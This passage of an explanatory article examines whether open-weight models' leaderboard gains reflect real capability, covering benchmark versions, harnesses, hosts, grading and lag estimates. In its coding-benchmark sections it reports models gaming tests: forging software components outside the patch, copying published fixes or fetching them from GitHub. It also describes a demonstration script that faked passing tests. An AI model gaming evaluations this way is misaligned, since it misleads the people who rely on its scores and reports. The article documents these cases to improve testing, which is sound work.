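# Open-weight language models and whether leaderboard progress tracks real capability

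## Open-weight models, leaderboards and the question between them

A large language model is, in practical terms, a file of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model handles text well. Some developers publish this file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. These models are called open-weight. Other developers keep the file private and sell access through a service, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their strongest systems. These models are called closed. Most comparisons between the two kinds rely on leaderboards, which are public rankings by score on standard tests. During 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, came within a few points of the top scores, and people who use and study them disagree about how much difference in capability those points represent.

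Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in late October 2026 and published the weights on November 4. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that was the fourth-best result overall and the best for an open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, was three months old and scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*.

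K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) as K3, and Moonshot did not train a new model from scratch in those three months. In a statement carried in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributes the upgrade to much more computing power in post-training, the stage in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on tasks and feedback. The eleven points might therefore mean that heavy post-training made the model much more capable overall, or that it made the model much better at the kinds of task in the index.

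### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though journalists and companies often use the two interchangeably. In software, it means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and that the program comes with its source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, issued one for AI in 2024. That definition requires the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

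Hardly any leading model meets that standard. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. It did not disclose the pretraining datasets or how it collected them, according to NVIDIA's listing of the model. The licences also carry conditions. Under the K3.1 Pro licence, a company that sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

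Developers have fairly obvious reasons to withhold training data. Much of it is copyrighted text, and a published inventory would help anyone who wanted to sue. How they choose and clean data is also among the things competitors would most like to copy, and publishing only the weights lets others use the model without learning how to reproduce it. As a result, outsiders cannot search the training data of a typical open-weight model, or of a closed one, for leaderboard test questions.

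Anyone can download an open-weight model, but some are too large for most people to run. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too much for a home computer, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. Most people who use a model of this size rent it from a hosting company, but a firm, university or government with a suitable cluster can run the model itself and retrain it as it likes.

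### Benchmarks, indexes and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer's terminal, and automatic checks then mark each result as a pass or a fail. An index combines several benchmarks into one weighted average. The current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, uses nine benchmarks, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter of the score. A leaderboard ranks models by a benchmark, an index or user votes.

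The benchmarks in the index change often. Artificial Analysis replaces a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and it no longer separates them. It removed three well-known benchmarks in January 2026 and a fourth, the science test GPQA Diamond, in September. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 at its launch in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but by the autumn its score had fallen to 44 because the index had become harder. Its upgrade, K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October and stands at 46 on version 5.0.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi*). Comparing K3's 57 in July with K3.1 Pro's 55 in October would wrongly suggest that the upgrade had made the model slightly worse.

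Some benchmarks are held-out tests, whose makers keep the questions and answers from developers and off the public web. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private material in its index to 40%, which it said was to prevent gaming, and the next version raised the share to 45%. Benchmarks differ in how much of their material is private. For CritPt, a set of physics problems, only the solutions are secret. AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks with thousands of source files, has a private test set, but Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of it, so developers can see what the tasks look like.

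### Three claims

When a model's score goes up, commentators tend to make three claims at once, though each needs different evidence: that the score rose, that the model improved at the tested skill, and that it became more capable in general.

To establish that the score rose, a tester must run both models on the same version of the test, with the same software and settings, and on enough tasks that luck is an unlikely explanation. To establish that the skill rose, the tester needs new tasks of the same kind that the model cannot have met in training, since a model that has memorised answers will score well without the skill. General capability is harder again. The evidence for it would be gains on many unlike tasks, including ones for which the developer had no chance to prepare, and better results in actual work. A model drilled on thousands of terminal exercises may really become good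 at terminal work and be no better at drafting a contract. (The reverse also happens: on a saturated test, a model can become more capable while its score hardly moves.)

The first claim is reasonably safe for the Kimi jump. Both scores appear to belong to version 4.3 of the index, whose test weights Artificial Analysis has published, so we can estimate where the eleven points came from by multiplying each test's weight by the change in its result. The K3 results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, and the K3.1 Pro results come from the table in IT之家, which includes some of Moonshot's own measurements. Two of the tests use Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work to another model's. The index converts a rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

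| Test | Kind of task | Private test set | Weight | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a terminal | No | 10% | 12.6% | 65.7% | 5.3 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | No | 10% | 1543 (Elo) | 1846 (Elo) | 1.5 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | Yes | 15% | 1496 (Elo) | 1678 (Elo) | 1.4 |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | No | 10% | 22.0% | 34.6% | 1.3 |
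| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | Yes | 5% | 58.3% | 73.3% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | No | 10% | 46.9% | 51.1% | 0.4 |

These six tests account for nearly all of the rise, and one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, accounts for about half of it. That test deserves some suspicion, because K3 scored 85.0% on the earlier version 2.1 but only 12.6% on version 4.0, where GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model of the same generation, scored 39.9%. K3's skill may have been specific to the older tasks. K3 may also have worked badly with the new testing software, in which case part of the later rise came from fixing that problem. Or Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on many tasks like the new ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and only some of these explanations involve a comparable gain in ability.

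The two private tests in the table contributed only about two points, but this understates the improvement on them because the conversion squeezes Elo ratings into a narrow band. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 182-point lead wins roughly three comparisons in four, so judges would clearly favour the newer model's work on business projects that Moonshot had not seen. This is decent evidence that the tested skill improved in office work, and some evidence for the broader claim.

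K3.1 Pro's score, three points from the top of an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, is weaker evidence that it had drawn level with the best closed models. Version 5 of the index added HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 in both, but it was much further from the top than it had been on the earlier index. It scored 39.4% on HLE-Diamond, against 60.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63.3% and 68.1% for the same two models.

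### From the Open LLM Leaderboard to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most downloadable models, started its Open LLM Leaderboard in the spring of 2023. Developers had been reporting scores obtained with different prompts and settings, so Hugging Face ran every submitted model through the same tests in the same way. The early tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on school science, everyday situations and academic subjects. Within about a year, the top models were all scoring near the ceiling on several of these tests, some models showed signs of having trained on the test questions, and users had found errors in the tests. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests with six harder benchmarks and rescaled the results so that random guessing scored zero.

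Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, nine months after launching the second version. By then, developers had turned to models that reason at length or act as agents, and Hugging Face staff worried that a ranking based on ageing tests would push people to improve the wrong things. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see this as the normal life of a benchmark. Someone designs a test to separate current models, developers raise their scores until the test is saturated, and everyone moves on.

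By then DeepSeek-R1 had changed expectations of open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and stock markets fell sharply on the news. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On the combined score of Cloutier and colleagues, R1 began 12.1 points behind its closed rival, whereas Meta's Llama-2-70B, in the previous generation, had begun 35.8 points behind. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the open-weight models of mid-2026.

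Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 led the open-weight models in January 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek each released a new model in a single week of April, and the best of the three scored six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the version of the index then in use. Kimi K3 followed in July, and by September it shared the open-weight lead with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. American open-weight models were far behind. The best of them in October, from Nvidia, scored 26.

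As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, with recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series close behind. The leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series, with Meta's Muse models near them.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, open-weight models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time they took to match the first closed model of a generation roughly halved with each generation, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists recent estimates of the lag at four to seven months. A plausible mechanism is that when a closed laboratory finds an advance, others work out how it was done, and some train on the leader's outputs. Results on AA-Briefcase, which has a private test set, also support this reading. At its launch, K3 ranked second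 there, behind Claude Fable 5, and scored 732 Elo points above the previous Kimi model. It is hard to attribute a gain of that size to leaked questions.

Sceptics answer that developers have learned to target the benchmarks. A laboratory can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on exercises that closely imitate it, without using any of the test questions. Cloutier and colleagues, whose measurements supply much of the case that open-weight models are catching up, make the same point. K3 beat Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because the products around it are better and largely because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for that work. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gave a similar warning on the day K3 appeared. Moonshot AI's own claims were more modest than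 those of some admirers, and its *Kimi K3* acknowledged that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Post-training is consistent with both explanations, so the argument is hard to settle. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts at tasks across hundreds of fields. Training that broad could produce general ability, or a large collection of separate skills suited to tests. Results from Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on how models handle long tasks from real users, offer some support for each view. K3.1 Pro did clearly better there than K3, but it ranked 13th among all models, well below its fourth place on the index. Closed developers can also train towards tests, so the sceptical argument bears on the gap between open and closed models only if open-weight developers do more of this or gain more from it.

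The answer matters for safety because the host of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests and cut off accounts. Nobody can do this for a copy of the weights on someone else's machines, and no developer can recall the copies. If open-weight models really are a few months behind, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available without supervision a few months later, which leaves only that time to prepare. If leaderboard scores overstate what open-weight models can do, there is more time, and a government that restricted these models because of their scores would take useful tools from researchers and small companies to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived.

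The sceptical reading is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model with real skill in one dangerous field can be misused even if it lacks general capability. On Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other common software, K3 solved 33.3% of the problems and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%, even though Moonshot had removed the cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training.

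## How a benchmark run turns a model into a score

A benchmark score depends on the model and on how the tester runs it, including the instructions, the software that carries out the model's commands, the time limit, the grading program and the computers that host the weights. Testers who make different choices can get different scores from identical weights. Some choices change a score by only a fraction of a point, while others change it by far more than the three points that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the top of the Intelligence Index in October.

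In SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, models repair and extend real open-source programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected the benchmark's tasks and grading and introduced a new version with 642 tasks. In one task, the model must make vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws, list the applications installed on a Mac. The model receives a written description and a copy of the code, and edits the code until it stops or runs out of time. Hidden tests then check the edited program. The score is the percentage of tasks the model solves.

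### Instructions

The original description of the vuls task omitted the requirement that the scanner use the name of an application's folder, without the ending ".app", when it cannot read the application's name. Models had no way of knowing this, so they produced "Sample.app" where the hidden test expected "Sample", and every run failed. After Dan and colleagues added the requirement, all five systems in their comparison solved the task.

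The prompt, the text a model receives before it starts, usually also sets the format of the answer, and the format alone can change the score a good deal. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran the model on three sets of school competition problems in mathematics, using a prompt that Z.ai supplies. The prompt contains no mathematics and tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% with the prompt, about level with Claude Opus 4.8, and 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI does not explain the difference, but the wording matches the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, so it may have appeared often in GLM-5.2's training data.

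Other prompts make little difference. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on the science test GPQA Diamond when testers varied the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain a spread of that size.

### The harness

A language model only produces text. To edit a program, it needs a harness, the software that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode, which programmers use in their daily work, add tools for searching and editing files and shorten the conversation record when it grows too long.

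Several comparisons suggest that the harness can substantially change a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer. On SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, Epoch AI puts the harness's effect at up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

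In many such comparisons, the testers ran each combination only once, but a second run of the same combination would also have given a different score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran unchanged set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found spreads of 2.2 to 6 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs of every model with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. On a larger set of easier tasks, eight of the twelve differences they measured were reliably within five points.

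They also found real effects for particular pairs of model and harness. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because some of its replies hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Dan and colleagues saw similar differences among three open-weight models. Changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and the weaker Inkling's by 7.5, although GLM-5.3 and K3 were so close to a perfect score that they had little room to move. A ranking made in one harness may therefore be wrong for a few models even if it is about right for most. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model in several harnesses when the aim is to judge the model itself.

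These results bear on Kimi K3's collapse between versions 2.1 and 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, for which a poor fit with the testing software is one possible explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the harness changed along with the tasks, from one called Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent. But K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 when it ran in mini-SWE-agent, about as many as in OpenCode, so the harder tasks look like the better explanation. (Repairing code and working through a terminal are similar enough for this to count as evidence, though they are not the same.)

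The harness also determines whether a model can look up the answer. The tasks in these coding tests come from public projects whose official fixes are on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had seemed to solve, and that it solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. Both teams now cut off internet access during the test.

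### Budget, effort and repeated attempts

Reasoning models tend to do better when they can write more. Testers control this through a reasoning-effort setting and through limits on time or on tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow. CAISI set a limit of 500,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a reduced weight. It says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers' and that the token limit, the prompt and the harness are likely reasons. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but its unfinished work still passed on 65 of those 78.

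A model also gives different answers to the same question on different tries. Artificial Analysis runs each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and reports the share of all attempts that succeed, called pass@1. Other rules give very different numbers, so a score means little unless the tester says which rule was used. If a model has an even chance of solving a task on each try, its pass@1 is 50%. Its score rises to 87.5% if one success in three tries is enough, and falls to 12.5% if all three must succeed.

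Repeated attempts do not make up for a small number of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For K3.1 Pro's 65.7% on 66 tasks, that is about six points, and three attempts per task reduce it somewhat. The rise from K3's 12.6% is far too large to be luck, but chance could easily produce a five-point lead on this test.

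### Extracting and grading the answer

On a multiple-choice test, a short program finds the answer in the model's reply. Artificial Analysis searches first for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, then tries several other patterns, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. A stricter program would mark some correct replies wrong because of their format. For open questions, Artificial Analysis uses another language model to decide whether the reply means the same thing as the correct answer, and the choice of that model also affects the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and one of its tests in August, scores rose slightly.

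In the vuls task, the answer is a patch, a list of changes to the code. The original SWE-Bench Pro graded the patch on the same virtual machine where the model had worked. To show the danger, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that fixed nothing but got full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". They now copy the patch to a clean machine before running the tests. This also caught a few models that had forged missing software components outside the patch.

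Grading errors were more common than cheating. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Some hidden tests checked for things the task description didn't mention, and in other cases the grading program failed. In 44 runs, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost credit because they had edited a file that the grader also needed to change. Other tests were so weak that code that did nothing could pass. On the coding test SciCode, Artificial Analysis failed correct but slow programs because of a 60-second limit. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and graded the models again.

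### Who hosts the model

Testers usually reach a closed model through its developer's own service, but with an open-weight model they have to choose a host or run the weights themselves. Some hosts run the weights better than others. Many quantize them, which means storing each number with fewer bits, to make the model cheaper to run. Hosts also write their own software to run models faster, and some of it has bugs.

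The best-known example is from August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis ran the model 32 times at each of several hosts on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% at six hosts and 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure, while a heavily compressed version from another company scored 36.7%. Azure was running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model ran at medium effort instead of the high effort the tester had requested. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

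*Token Arena* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 19 hosting services offering the same model still differed by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 4.8 points on a combined score. Epoch AI found hosts that cut replies short, returned empty ones or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. It also found that hosts served new models worse than established ones. This makes open and closed models harder to compare, because people most want independent scores in the first days after a release, when an open-weight model is most likely to run badly.

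Compression sometimes gets more blame for lost performance than it deserves. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) examined published results for mid-sized open-weight models and found that many of the reported losses from quantization were smaller than the tests' random error. Moderate compression may reduce performance very little, but a wrong setting can reduce it a lot and is harder for a customer to notice.

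Developers report results from set-ups they know well. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. A developer's score can be well above an independent one without dishonesty. The developer's score is closer to the model's best performance, while the independent score may be closer to what an ordinary customer gets.

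CAISI dealt with this by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a version with eight bits per weight because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It then checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. If an evaluator gets the same scores as the developer on known tests, a low score on a new test is more likely to reflect the model than a faulty installation. However, both tests consist of short questions, so they might not reveal faults in tool calling, which Willison singles out as especially easy for hosts to get wrong.

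Artificial Analysis has turned the same idea into a regular service for customers. In August 2026 it began comparing hosts of GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own installation of the official weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Which results developers announce

Even if every score is accurate, a developer can choose which ones to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identified 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers featured in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of a single model. AIME 2025, the most common benchmark, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

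Open and closed developers also favoured different tests. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was the most popular benchmark in announcements of open-weight models but only the 14th most popular in announcements of closed ones. A reader comparing the two groups from their announcements would often have found no common test.

This does not prove that developers hid bad results. Some benchmarks are specialised. For example, a test of video understanding is no use for a model that handles only text. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often give more scores. But a developer that runs twenty tests and advertises only its eight best results makes its model look better than it is, and outsiders who see only those eight cannot tell by how much.

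### Combining tests into an index

An independent index removes this freedom by putting every model through the same tests, but its maker still chooses the tests and their weights. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) gives Mistral Large 4's scores in the four categories of version 5.0 of the index: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. With equal weights, the total is 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the total would be 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, it would be 23.4.

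The choice of tests can matter even more for measuring the gap between two models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on nine benchmarks, and the gap between their simple average scores varies greatly depending on which benchmarks are included.

| Benchmarks averaged | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | 97.3 | 96.7 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics and science (5) | 91.6 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
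| All nine, weighted equally | 70.6 | 77.2 | −6.6 |
| Software and cybersecurity (4) | 44.4 | 58.6 | −14.2 |

The two models score about the same on the mathematics tests because those tests are saturated. Including saturated tests in an average makes the gap between the models look smaller. Open-weight models would appear to have caught up on an index full of such tests, but far behind on one made only of the hardest software tasks.

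Changes to a real index can have similar effects. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version that upgraded three tests, dropped another and gave more weight to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. In July both models scored 44, so Kimi's lead had disappeared. CAISI uses item response theory instead of a plain average. This statistical method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, but its results also depend on which tests CAISI includes.

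## How scores are converted into a lag in months

A ten-point lead on an index is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into a lag, which is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so ten points near the top may represent much more progress than ten points near the bottom. The lag avoids this problem because analysts only need to know which closed models scored at least as high as the open-weight one. But they define the lag in several ways, and their estimates for 2026 range from two months to eight or more.

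### The lag at release

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date *D*, and the model scores *S*. If *T* is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored *S* or more, the lag at release is *D* − *T*.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this for the main open-weight releases since 2024. He used the Progress Index, on which Artificial Analysis puts old and new models on a single scale, because the tests in its Intelligence Index change too often. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. (Counting from the model's launch on Moonshot's own service would make the lag several days shorter.)

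By December 3 the lag had grown by 29 days to 93, because no open-weight model better than K3.1 Pro had appeared. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. Unless another open-weight model overtook K3 in the meantime, the lag had reached about 195 days just before K3.1 Pro came out. Lags at release are therefore low points, and the average over all days is higher.

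A new closed model does not change the lag. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on December 3 with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro's 337. The lag would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 400, because it depends only on when a closed model first reached 337. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives a similar warning about Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In June, that model was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which also scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

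### Looking back and looking forward

The 93-day lag measures how old K3.1 Pro's level of performance is. People who have to prepare for misuse would usually rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that yet, because no open-weight model had reached Fable 5.2's score by December 3.

An analyst can date a gap by when the closed model opened it or by when an open-weight model closed it. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates this with o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which passed several of the same score thresholds about 4.3 months apart, in September 2024 and January 2025. The length of the gap is the same either way, but the choice of date affects any chart of the trend. If the analyst uses the closed model's date, the most recent part of the chart can include only closed models that an open-weight model has already matched. A chart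 drawn in December 2026 would include a closed model from that September if it took two months to match, but not if it took nine, so the gap would seem to be shrinking even if it was not. The paper avoids this by using the open-weight model's date.

Forecasts of the lag also depend on which measure is used. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since 2024. The line reached zero around December 3, 2026, but he did not believe the forecast. He then did the same for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown somewhat. Raschka's figure for the lag on December 3 was 93 days, based on a different index from Artificial Analysis.

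### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Finding the first closed model that matched an open-weight one requires scores on the same scale, but models from different years have often been run on different tests. The usual solution is item response theory (IRT), which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an IRT estimate.

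CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time if it is two units above.

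CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from a table of successes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. It chooses the values that best fit the table. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

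The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The one-parameter model therefore assumes that the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI multiplies the abilities by about 174 to get a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that 400 points on this scale multiply the odds of success by 10. In the DeepSeek evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore have a 61% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving,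 a 93% chance where V4 Pro has 50%, and a 99% chance where V4 Pro has 90%. The same difference in ability thus produces a much larger gap in scores on a hard test than on an easy one.

Each score has error bars of ±28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds probably lies between 11 and 18. Scores based on little testing have wider error bars. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so its error bars were wider than the other models'.

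The error bars do not account for the assumption that one number can describe a model. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on both FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience and 46% on ARC-AGI-2. If a single ability explained performance on both tests, V4 Pro's two scores should also have been about the same. The figure of 800 is a compromise between such results, and it depends on CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally.

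CAISI converts the scores into months by plotting them against release dates, drawing trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind, partly because the scores included tests that are not public.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Because benchmarks saturate, no single test covers both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way to join many tests into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

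σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which CAISI's version does not have. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
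|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only when their ability is close to its difficulty.

The index combines 41 benchmarks, ranging from simple tests of common sense and school arithmetic, which would be trivial for recent models, to long tasks for agents. Nobody has to run a 2026 model on the old tests, because models from the years between were tested on both old and newer ones, and their results show how much harder the newer ones are. The comparison is only as reliable as these overlaps, and many of the oldest scores come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and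 90%, because results near zero or 100% contain little information.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under its current method, these two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI says that when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

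The error bars on models' scores can be wider than the differences between them. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range from 155.4 to 165.8. Overlapping ranges do not necessarily mean the two models are tied, because some of the error would raise or lower both scores together. Epoch AI therefore drew many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated the whole index for each, and compared the models within each sample.

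### Comparing the estimates

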